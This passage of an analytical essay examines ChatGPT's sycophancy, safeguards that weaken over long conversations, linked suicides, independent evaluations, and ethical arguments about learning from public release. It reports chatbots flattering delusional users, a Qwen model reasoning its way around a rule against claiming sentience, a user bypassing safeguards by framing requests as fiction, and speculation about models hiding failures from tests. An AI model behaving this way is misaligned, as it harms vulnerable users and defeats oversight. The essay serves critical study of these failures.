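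On 4 August, about five months after the emails, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI has since started searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm, so it should notice such failures sooner. But it had the conversations all along and could have started searching them without waiting for a death.

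### Understanding

By April 2025, researchers already had a name for sycophancy, knew its cause and had at least one working test for it. A researcher had warned about "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) traces chatbots' eagerness to please directly to how developers train them, citing a study that Sharma and colleagues first released in 2023. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) credits the same study with showing that RLHF steers models towards answers that match the user's views over truthful ones.

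Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Krueger tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

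OpenAI learned from release how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it said it had not seen as much even a year before. This is hard to learn in a laboratory. OpenAI also learned that changes which look harmless one at a time can combine badly, and that its automated tests and A/B tests could miss the same fault. It might have learned both of these before launch from a sycophancy test like Anthropic's. It seems, therefore, that OpenAI could have learned most of what it did about sycophancy itself with less harm.

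OpenAI's understanding was also incomplete after the rollback. It restored a version from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because the March version was better at math, science and coding. Adam Raine died 13 days before the April update reached anyone, so in the last two weeks of his life he was presumably using the March version that OpenAI later restored.

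### Correcting the failure in long conversations

The second failure occurred in conversations that lasted hours or weeks. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, then give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. This is dangerous because the people who depend most on a chatbot tend to have the longest conversations with it. Tests that grade one reply to one message can't detect this failure.

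OpenAI responded in stages. It had begun showing break reminders in early August, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model that month. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that the company would soon send some conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Parental controls, introduced later in September, let parents link to a teenager's account, switch off memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

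OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October. On 27 October, it reported that the update had cut replies falling short of its standards by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental health emergencies and about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the version released on 15 August. OpenAI estimated these figures from real use, against standards it wrote itself. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the figures a lot.

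Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. OpenAI had already reported that the first GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further cut of 65% would bring the total reduction to about 74% (0.75 × 0.35 leaves about 26% of the original number). The clinicians' figure may be lower because they saw deliberately hard cases rather than ordinary traffic. It is safer to quote because it relies less on OpenAI's automated grading.

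The October report also put the new model's reliability in difficult long conversations at over 95%. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced a further 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the share of safe responses rose by 50%, it can't have been above two-thirds beforehand, so the tests must have been different from those behind the 95% figure. OpenAI had evidently built harder tests and found a good deal left to fix. Learning ought to work this way, but it also means that the 95% figure was much less reassuring than it sounded.

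The May update also covered risks that build up across separate conversations. A second model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time if a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in such cases improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

Protections based on age took longer. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced on 20 January that ChatGPT would estimate whether users were under 18 from clues such as the times of day they were active, and would restrict violent or romantic role play and depictions of self-harm for those it judged to be minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced in August a separate version for users the system judges to be teenagers. For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature,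 available from May, that may alert a friend or relative the user has chosen.

The table shows the estimated correction time for each failure. The last row assumes that GPT-4o's safeguards already weakened in long conversations when the model launched in May 2024, which is likely but not certain.

| Failure | Reached users | Fix reached users | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the April update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 days |
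| Sycophancy in the March version, for most users | Late March 2025 | August 2025 (GPT-5 became the default) | 4 to 5 months |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o, for subscribers who kept it | Late March 2025 or earlier | 13 February 2026 (GPT-4o left ChatGPT) | At least 10 months |
| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | May 2024 | October 2025, with a further fix in May 2026 | 17 months to the first fix, 24 to the second |

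At the invented rate of two deaths a week, the April update would have contributed to one or two deaths before the rollback. Seventeen months of weak safeguards would have contributed to nearly 150, about three times California's figure of 50.

### What independent tests found

Outside researchers have confirmed that later OpenAI models behave better than GPT-4o. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT through the chat window, as ordinary users do. A second AI played someone drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of psychosis, in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded every reply. After weighting for severity, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5. GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more common as the conversation went on. GPT-5 still averaged nearly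 one instance of sycophancy per turn.

The researchers also tested GPT-5 through the API. In a similar test in August, it had shown about ten times more harmful than helpful behavior, but by the time of their test the ratio had reversed. OpenAI's October update may be the reason. If so, the update helped, but it also means that a safety test of a chatbot can be out of date within two months.

The most realistic test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm. The researchers gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored its next reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a model from 2026. These rates are far higher than in everyday use because the researchers deliberately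 chose harmful conversations.

OpenAI had made the problem worse before making it better, since GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, scored 32.3%. Adding 350 earlier messages to a conversation still raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in someone who expressed suicidal thoughts, from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behavior as the preceding conversation grew, so the weakness that OpenAI admitted in August 2025 had shrunk but not gone away.

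A model can recognize that a user is unwell and still respond badly. In November and December 2025, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary user gradually developing psychosis (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, 2026). Four psychology students rated the replies. GPT-4o first described the user's state in clinical terms on day 22. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14, but neither advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Four models from other companies never described the user's state in clinical terms. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3 and immediately told the user to disengage, which the researchers considered premature.

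The reasoning model was the slower of the two GPT-5.1 versions, though with one conversation per model, that could easily be chance. Moore and colleagues also found that extra reasoning made no statistically clear difference to GPT-5.4's scores in any category. OpenAI planned to send people in distress to reasoning models based on its own finding that they follow safety guidelines more consistently, but neither test offers much support for this.

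The most recent test gives the most reason to doubt that the lessons last. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies. An imaginary user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended help, and 99.7% of the time it did so in its first reply. But the chatbots varied widely in how long they persisted after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94.

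A chatbot could keep urging the user to get outside help and still respond poorly in other ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always repeated this advice but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The Claude models rarely repeated the advice but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from getting it. The chatbots that stopped urging outside help soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The researchers used the API without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so ChatGPT itself might do better.

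In all five chatbots whose old and new versions could be compared, the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines. The researchers couldn't tell why. Developers may improve what people measure. Regulators and safety tests have concentrated on whether a chatbot offers a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, and every chatbot is now close to perfect at that. Adam Raine's case was about what happens afterwards, since ChatGPT had already referred him to help many times.

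### Do later cases show the same pattern?

Families and their lawyers say that the harm has continued. Checking this requires knowing which model each person was using, rather than when the lawsuit was filed, because many suits filed in 2026 may concern conversations with GPT-4o from before the fixes.

Mathias Habib's case is more telling. Tech Justice Law (2026) does not name the model he used, and expects his case to join a proceeding that it says concerns GPT-4o's design. But by his family's account, he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in late March 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March. Unless he reached an older model some other way, he was talking to one that OpenAI had built after it admitted both failures.

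If the allegations are true, the October update did not prevent a failure of the kind it was meant to reduce. Twenty-two days after ChatGPT allegedly helped a man schedule his last posts, OpenAI announced its fix for risks that build up across conversations. The tests suggest that such failures have become rarer. One case can't show whether that is so, but it does count against any claim that they ended with GPT-4o.

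### Remembering the lesson when users object

In October 2025, OpenAI made some of what it had learned routine by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. It has been less consistent when safety has reduced its popularity.

GPT-4o is the clearest example. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after an outcry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The company had admitted that same month that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion and dependency. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose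 it each day, which could have been several hundred thousand people. Outside developers could still use it through the API.

OpenAI had some reason to bring GPT-4o back, since some users felt they had lost a friend, and suddenly taking a companion away could itself harm a person who depends on it. By late October, OpenAI was also moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which should have protected some of the people who stayed with GPT-4o. But the reasons it gave for bringing the model back were about users' work and tastes, not about withdrawing it safely.

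Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the month of OpenAI's big safety update, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything, so this need not have brought back the old problem of excessive agreement. GPT-5.4's scores suggest that later models did not return to GPT-4o's level.

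Release exposed real failures, and independent tests confirm that OpenAI then substantially reduced them. But OpenAI also launched one update despite its testers' doubts, restored another that its chief executive had called sycophantic, and kept GPT-4o available for half a year after admitting its faults, in each case at least partly to keep users happy. It acted within days when a fault annoyed its users but took months when many of them enjoyed it. The learning-while-weak argument assumes that developers correct the failures that release reveals, but correcting sycophancy often means taking away something people like.

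### Would the lessons help with stronger systems?

Some of the fixes are too specific to carry over to other kinds of AI. A hotline number or a reminder to take a break does not make an AI agent safer when managing a company's servers. This already matters because OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents, inside ChatGPT in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix note in their article.

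The notes on earlier signs of danger are more promising. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Someone planning an attack can split a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces, and a system that remembers the earlier pieces is more likely to recognize the plan. But an attacker will try to defeat the system, for instance by opening new accounts. Most people in distress will not, so success with them would be weak evidence that the system works against attackers.

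The lessons OpenAI learned about its own procedures should carry over best. Developers shouldn't check a model with the same kind of approval they used to train it, and this applies as much to an agent that reports on its own work as to a chatbot that comments on a business plan. Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation, and because agents work for hours at a time, developers have good reason to test safeguards over long tasks.

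Greater ability alone may not solve the problem. Moore and colleagues found that larger and newer models were not uniformly better. They also read the reasoning of one model from the Chinese Qwen family as it talked with a user about whether AI is sentient. The model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but got around this rule by reasoning that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love.

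Of the lessons from chatbots, OpenAI's way of correcting failures may apply least well to agents. It learned about both failures from conversations that people could read afterwards, and it could undo the April update in a day by restoring an older model. That would not recover money an agent had sent or files it had deleted. Users also complained about the flattery because they could see it, and nobody would complain about a fault in work that nobody checks.

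## Who bears the cost of learning by release

Even if no present model can cause a catastrophe and developers do learn from the failures of the models they release, it doesn't follow that they may let users come to harm. Most of the benefit goes to other people, because a user who dies can't use the improved version. The users also never agreed to be a source of lessons, and some of them were children. Adam Raine's parents believed ChatGPT was a study tool, his father told the Senate.

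People may sometimes put others at risk without asking. Drivers do this to pedestrians every day, and a ban on all such risks would rule out most of ordinary life. The objection therefore has to depend on which risks people may impose on others, and for what purpose.

### Three verdicts on a one-in-a-million risk

In an example with invented figures, a developer releases a chatbot to a million people. Each gets a benefit worth $20 and runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying because of the chatbot, so on average one person dies. To compare the harm with the benefit, we can count a death as a loss of $10 million.

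The simplest standard adds up the expected benefits and harms, regardless of who gains and who loses. The benefits come to $20 million and the expected loss to $10 million, so by this standard the developer should go ahead.

Contractualism, a moral theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other*, rejects this kind of adding. It holds that an action is right if the developer could justify it to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that a person may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and that the strongest single objection decides. A million people who would each lose $20 therefore can't combine their complaints to outweigh the complaint of one person who would die.

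Contractualists disagree about when people should make their objections. On the ex ante version, people object before anyone knows how things will turn out, and they discount each possible harm by how unlikely it is. Each user in the example weighs $20 against an expected loss of $10 (a millionth of $10 million) and so has no reason to object. When everyone has the same benefit and the same risk, this standard always gives the same answer as the sum, because the sum is one person's gamble multiplied by a million.

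Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 die. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, applies the case to one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for her and the second 9.99. The same goes for every other child. Frick can therefore tell the family of a child who dies that the second vaccine was in that child's best interest when the doctors had to choose.

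On the ex post version, people raise their objections after the expected results have occurred. In the chatbot example, someone has died so that others could each have $20, and no user would have lost anything comparable if the developer had withheld the chatbot. The ex post version therefore forbids the release. It also favors the vaccine that paralyzes. Scanlon originally held this view, but Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

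The ex post view seems to forbid far too much. Airliners occasionally shed parts, so someone on the ground will eventually be badly hurt, and that person could veto all of aviation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, limits the veto to foreseeable harm. He treats harm as foreseeable once each of n people faces a risk of about 1/n. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death in the chatbot example is about 63%. With ten million users it is above 99.99%, and with a billion users we should expect about 1,000 deaths. On this view, adding users can make a release wrong even if the product stays as safe for each of them.

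The ex ante view has the opposite fault of allowing too much. Suikkanen describes a rule that picks a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments against their will. The rule might be a good gamble for everyone because of the medical progress, but it is plainly wrong. The learning-while-weak argument is uncomfortably similar, although nobody forces people to use a chatbot, and they get something useful from it.

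Ex ante contractualists can answer that people may object to how a practice treats them as well as to its likely results. Endörfer gives the examples of unfair conduct and conduct that threatens autonomy. People could also make this kind of objection if a company exposed them to a fault it knew about without telling them.

### Does the user gain from the lesson?

So far the example has left out what the developer learns. Suppose the service is worth only $5 to each user, but the lessons from releasing it are worth $50 million to people who will use later models. Total expected benefits now exceed total expected losses by $45 million. But each present user has an expected loss of $10 and an expected gain of $5, so ex ante contractualism forbids the release. On this standard, a developer can't justify a user's risk by pointing to what other people will learn from it.

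A defender of release can reasonably reply that the lessons also protect present users. If the lessons lower a user's own chance of dying in a later AI disaster by more than one in two million, that benefit is worth more than the missing $5, and the gamble becomes acceptable again. A reduction that small is easy to believe. The reply might even satisfy an ex post contractualist, since the people who would die in the disaster have as serious a complaint as the user who dies now. But it works only if the developer needed this release to learn the lessons.

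### When the company could know who is in danger

The example also spreads the risk evenly, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that all the risk falls on 1,000 of the million users, people who have told the chatbot that they are planning suicide. The expected total is still one death and $20 million of benefit. But each of the thousand now faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, an expected loss of $10,000, in return for $20. They can reasonably reject the release, so ex ante contractualism now forbids it, as the ex post view already did.

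Frick's third vaccine has the same structure. It cures 999,000 children and is useless for 1,000 others, whom doctors can identify in advance from their genes. About as many children die as with the second vaccine, but Frick rejects this one because nobody can tell those 1,000 children that it was a good bet for them.

If the doctors could find the 1,000 children only with a very expensive test, Frick would let them use the vaccine without testing, provided that there are justifiable limits on what they can be expected to spend. Rüger thinks this makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weak. You must let the villain either kill the person in the weak box or leave the other 25 with minor disfigurements, which reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her, according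 to contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 under the first option and 9.52 under the second, so on the ex ante view you should let her die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

His objection is serious for chatbots, because a company that never looked for vulnerable users could treat every user as facing the same tiny average risk. Frick's limit on spending offers some protection against this, since searching chat logs that a company already holds costs little compared with testing a million children. In written answers to senators, Raine said his family believes OpenAI's systems were flagging Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI had the information it needed to treat him as a person in danger rather than as one user in several hundred million. Such flags are often wrong, but even if half the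 flagged users in the example were in no danger, the average risk among all those flagged would be one in 2,000.

If talking to a chatbot prevents more suicides in this group than it contributes to, its members benefit from the release on average. Nobody has shown whether it does.

### Compensation

Endörfer's main concern is what society owes the victims of a risk it was right to allow. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an airliner. Ten million people live under flight paths, as he does, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would make up for the arm. Society could pay each victim that amount or give everyone at risk 50 cents in advance. The offers have the same expected value, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the first and would have to prefer the second if it rose to a dollar, which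 Endörfer calls callous.

A free chatbot is rather like the 50 cents in that everyone gets a modest benefit up front, but this doesn't answer the complaint of the few who are badly hurt. Ex post contractualism can permit a risky practice if it fully compensates its victims, and money could do much to compensate someone who has lost months to psychosis. But as Endörfer says, nothing compensates a person for death. When a practice kills people, the ex post view again forbids it, unless banning it would lead to at least as many deaths.

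### The rules for research on people

Medical regulators have had to settle similar questions in practice, because medical experiments also expose some people to risk to gain knowledge that helps others. American rules are more lenient for research that poses only minimal risk. The US Department of Health and Human Services defines this as harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. For an average adult, a one-in-a-million risk of death might qualify, but a one-in-a-thousand risk would not.

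Researchers normally need informed consent, which participants can withdraw at any time. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also allows a review board's approval of a study to be suspended or ended. The Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, requires researchers to be ready to stop an experiment. The Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's own code, puts participants' rights and interests ahead of the knowledge to be gained.

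HHS rules give children in research extra protection. Children who are able to agree must do so actively, since "mere failure to object" doesn't count, and at least one parent must normally give permission. If the risk is more than minimal but the child may benefit directly, the benefit must justify the risk, and the balance between them must be at least as good as the available alternatives offer. If the child won't benefit, the risk may be only a minor increase over minimal, the study must be likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition, and both parents must normally agree. Research outside these categories needs approval from the Secretary of HHS, who must first consult experts and allow public comment.

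A company's late-night chatbot conversations about suicide with a 16-year-old would probably not have fit any of these categories. For a child in crisis, the alternatives include a parent or a doctor. If the purpose was to learn how to make later models safe, the conversations would have exceeded the limit of a minor increase in risk.

These rules cover research that HHS conducts or funds, so they don't govern a company launching a product with its own money. But a product launch can closely resemble research. OpenAI gave its April 2025 update to some users and compared their reactions with other people's, much as a clinical trial tests a drug. A university team running the same comparison on a federal grant would normally have had to go to a review board first.

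### Society as the place of experiment

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why a new cancer drug needs a decade of trials when Apple could simply put the iPhone on sale, though nobody knew what near-universal smartphone use would do to people. The question comes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who regards introducing any technology with little operating experience behind it as a social experiment.

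Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, starts from a position close to OpenAI's. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, society has come to depend on it. Prediction helps only a little and can draw attention to thrilling, unlikely scenarios and away from more important problems. He therefore favors introducing a technology gradually, watching for effects and adjusting along the way. This is iterative deployment, but he attaches conditions to it.

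He doesn't insist on individual consent, because it is often impossible to find everyone a technology may affect, because any one of them could veto it, and because nobody can inform people of unknown risks. The first two reasons are weaker for chatbots than for nuclear power. Most people at risk are users, whom the company can ask, and one person's refusal doesn't stop anyone else from using the product. But a user can't consent for someone like Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her.

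Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions from the medical codes. The table compares them with ChatGPT's record.

| Condition | Met? | ChatGPT's record |
|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn the risks | Not for sycophancy | A test for it already existed |
| Monitoring that respects privacy | Late | In March 2025, investigators were not yet looking for distress |
| Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Partly | Quick rollback in April 2025, but GPT-4o returned after its withdrawal |
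| Containment of risks | Partly | Safeguards weakened in long conversations |
| Deliberate scaling up | No | Open to the general public from the start |
| Flexibility and no lock-in | Partly | Engineers can replace a model, but some users resist |
| No damage to resilience | Unclear | It may take the place of people who could help |
| Reasonable hope of social benefit | Yes | Hundreds of millions of people choose to use it |
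| Clear responsibilities | No | Courts have yet to settle what OpenAI owes users |
| Informed users | Mostly no | OpenAI admitted the weakness in long conversations only in August 2025 |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | No | None approved the launch |
| Users' influence over the experiment | Weak | Users can rate answers and complain |
| Freedom to withdraw | Formally | Anyone can stop, but dependence makes it hard |
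| Protection or exclusion of vulnerable people | Late | Parental controls arrived in September 2025 |
| Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Doubtful | People in distress run much of the risk |
| Reversible harm, or compensation | No | Death is irreversible, and OpenAI contests the families' claims |

Van de Poel treats these conditions as obligations that a good enough moral reason can override, not as a checklist, and he expects people to revise them with experience. Most new consumer technologies would probably fail the condition about democratic approval. OpenAI's worst failures are the ones it could have avoided while still releasing the product. It could have admitted users in stages, told them what it didn't know about long conversations, and kept minors out until it had protections for them. These steps would have meant fewer users or a delay, but OpenAI would still have learned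 almost as much.

### Ordinary defects and the cost of delay

Every product turns out to have defects once people use it. Drugs prove to have rare side effects after years of trials, and carmakers recall cars that passed every test, so it would be unfair to demand a perfect chatbot. But a drug company has to run trials before selling a drug and warn patients about what it found. Comparing chatbots to these products also changes the argument for releasing them, because carmakers don't offer recalls as a reason for selling cars. If a chatbot is an ordinary product, its maker should defend it as useful and reasonably safe, and the lessons from its release are a by-product.

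Users benefit from chatbots, unlike the subjects of an experiment that offers them nothing, and for most users the risk is probably worth taking. But a company can often provide the benefit without the danger. A teenager who wants help with chemistry homework doesn't need a confidant that remembers his darkest thoughts, so the value of homework help can't justify the risk of giving him one.

The most serious reply is that delay also harms people. Endörfer discusses ambulances, which society allows to run red lights although this sometimes kills people. If one person dies in an accident with a speeding ambulance but two would die waiting for a slower one, even an ex post contractualist can permit the speeding, because each death is an equally grave loss and the second life saved breaks the tie. Some students have credited a chatbot with halting their suicidal thoughts, so a ban on chatbots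 might also lead to deaths.

Nobody knows whether a ban on chatbots would cause more deaths than it prevented, but the realistic alternative to releasing a model was usually a delay rather than a ban. If OpenAI had spent two more months testing GPT-4o, most people would have gone on using GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Paying subscribers would have kept GPT-4 Turbo, which later did better than GPT-4o in a test of replies to delusional users. Users would have had a less capable assistant for two more months. Delay would have been much harder to justify if people had had no chatbot at all.

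### Could volunteers have taught the same lessons?

The Nuremberg Code allows an experiment on people only if there is no other way to get the knowledge. Van de Poel's first condition is similar, and the contractualist defense of release also depends on there being no other way.

Laboratory testers tend to miss a fault that shows up in only one conversation in a million. A developer needs about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 100,000 adult volunteers each had one conversation a day, they would reach that number in a month. At the invented rate of two deaths a week among 900 million users, the chance that this trial would contribute to even one death is about one in 1,000. The developer would learn from bad replies, which are far more common than deaths and can be corrected before anyone dies.

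Volunteers would also have shown what people use a chatbot for. OpenAI was surprised by how many users sought deeply personal advice, but it didn't need hundreds of millions of people to find this out. It later estimated that 0.15% of its users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, 150 of 100,000 volunteers would have shown such signs, enough to establish that the problem was real, and OpenAI could have offered them help.

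But a careful developer might screen those 150 people out and miss faults that appear only in conversations with them. Simulated users can fill part of the gap. Researchers have since used them to find sycophancy and weakening safeguards without endangering anyone, but simulated users can't show whether a real person gets better or worse. To find that out, developers could work with consenting adults in treatment while clinicians monitor their conversations, as the researchers behind the therapy chatbot Therabot did.

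Some lessons do need more time or more users. Dependence may take longer than a month to develop, and studying adults can't show how teenagers will behave. A staged release could run for longer and admit teenagers later, with their parents' permission. The effect on the suicide rate seems to be the only important lesson that requires tens of millions of users. ChatGPT has had that many for years, but nobody has published a finding on whether it changes the suicide rate.

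Smaller trials would have missed some faults, such as those caused by combinations of circumstances that occur once in a billion conversations. But sycophancy and weak safeguards in long conversations were far more common, so the claim that OpenAI had to learn about them from the general public is not convincing.

### What Raine asked Congress to do

In written answers in October 2025, Raine asked Congress to require the safety testing that he says OpenAI chose to skip, to enforce transparency, and to impose real penalties on companies that gamble with children's lives. Of these, required testing best fits the argument from necessity, because it would make developers use the less harmful ways of learning first.

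He also wanted ChatGPT to have no conversations about self-harm with minors, because he thought they take the place of people who could step in. A flat refusal would prevent the worst replies, but it might leave a teenager who has told nobody else with no one to turn to, so ChatGPT would also have to offer a way to reach a person. The refusal would also work only when the system detected such conversations. By his father's account, Adam got past ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting his questions as fiction.

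Raine said parents should not carry the responsibility and a public awareness campaign would not solve the problem. He cited a Washington Post columnist who had bypassed OpenAI's new parental controls within minutes. Parental permission, which the research rules rely on, gives little protection if parents don't know what they are permitting or can't enforce a refusal.

Senator Cory Booker asked Raine about terms of service that force disputes into arbitration, a private process, and treat chat logs as a company's own data. Raine answered that no company should be able to hide evidence of harm to children behind fine print. Secrecy also undermines the case for learning by release, because other developers can't learn from a death if the family's evidence stays private, and some of their users may be hurt by the same fault.

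## Whether small harms and catastrophe can be kept apart

The learning-while-weak argument is easiest to defend if one grants that chatbots can gravely harm individuals but denies that they endanger the world. This defense works only if the two dangers are separate, and they may not be. The fault that makes a chatbot harm a user might also make a stronger system cause a catastrophe. Small harms might add up to a large one. A release might bring dangerous systems closer by speeding up competition, even if it hurts no user. The defense also works only while models are weak.

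### Does one fault cause both?

Nate Soares, a prominent voice in AI safety, told the Guardian that Adam Raine's death pointed to fundamental problems with controlling AI (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). Nobody at OpenAI wanted a chatbot that draws teenagers towards suicide. Soares argued that if developers can't prevent this in a weak model, the same problem will be far more dangerous in a superintelligent one.

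Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give the full argument in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their evidence is that chatbots will readily explain why nobody should flatter a person who is losing touch with reality, yet they flatter such people anyway, and went on doing so for months while their developers tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training gives a model "brittle proxies" for the goals its developers have in mind, rough substitutes that match those goals in familiar situations and diverge from them elsewhere. They do not claim that today's small social harms will grow into bigger ones.

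One example is Allan Brooks, whom a chatbot had led into a delusion. He escaped it partly by asking a second chatbot, which quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. New York Times journalists then tested the second chatbot and found that it could behave the same way as the first.

They also imagine a man named John, who agrees that flattery is bad for people on the edge of psychosis and then flatters his friends who are in that state. Nobody should give John enormous power, even if those friends were already fragile and he is helpful to everyone else. The chat log is therefore enough evidence for the argument, which doesn't depend on whether the person would have been all right without the chatbot, the question that makes the lawsuits so hard.

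A critic can reply that a weak safeguard and a model with aims of its own are different failures. A weak safeguard stops working under certain conditions, such as late in a long conversation, but the model isn't trying to get around it. Engineers can look for those conditions, retrain the model and expect the fix to hold. A model with its own aims would have a reason to behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and retraining it on the failures people notice might only teach it to hide them.

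Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They write that chatbots don't seem to cause psychosis strategically. ChatGPT doesn't, for example, persuade a hedge fund manager to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. They also expected companies to reduce the problem with patches, and they note OpenAI's report that GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% in tests designed to provoke them. They think such patches suppress a symptom without fixing its cause.

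Their claim that developers tried hard and failed is more doubtful. OpenAI restored or kept sycophantic models partly to keep users happy, and the Raine family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT worked as designed. If the lawyers are right, a company with different priorities could have avoided the harm, which would be damning for OpenAI but fairly encouraging about whether anyone can control AI.

A rough calculation with invented probabilities shows how much the chatbot record should change someone's mind. Suppose a person gives even odds to two hypotheses, that developers can't reliably shape what models do and that they can if they make the effort. Months of harmful flattery might have a 90% chance under the first hypothesis and a 50% chance under the second, since a company can also be slow for commercial reasons. This raises the odds in favor of the first hypothesis to 1.8 to 1, a probability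 of 64%. But delusional replies became much rarer in later models. If that had a 60% chance under the first hypothesis and a 90% chance under the second, the odds fall to 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. The assumed probabilities would have to be very different for this record to settle the question.

### What evidence would decide

It would help to know whether fixes generalize. If engineers train a model to stop praising bad business plans and it also stops assuring programmers that broken code works, they have probably changed something general. If the flattery disappears from the tested cases but turns up in others, Yudkowsky and Soares are right to expect problems to reappear elsewhere after each fix. Nearly every chatbot now offers help when someone first mentions suicide, but newer versions stop offering it sooner when the person refuses, which fits that forecast.

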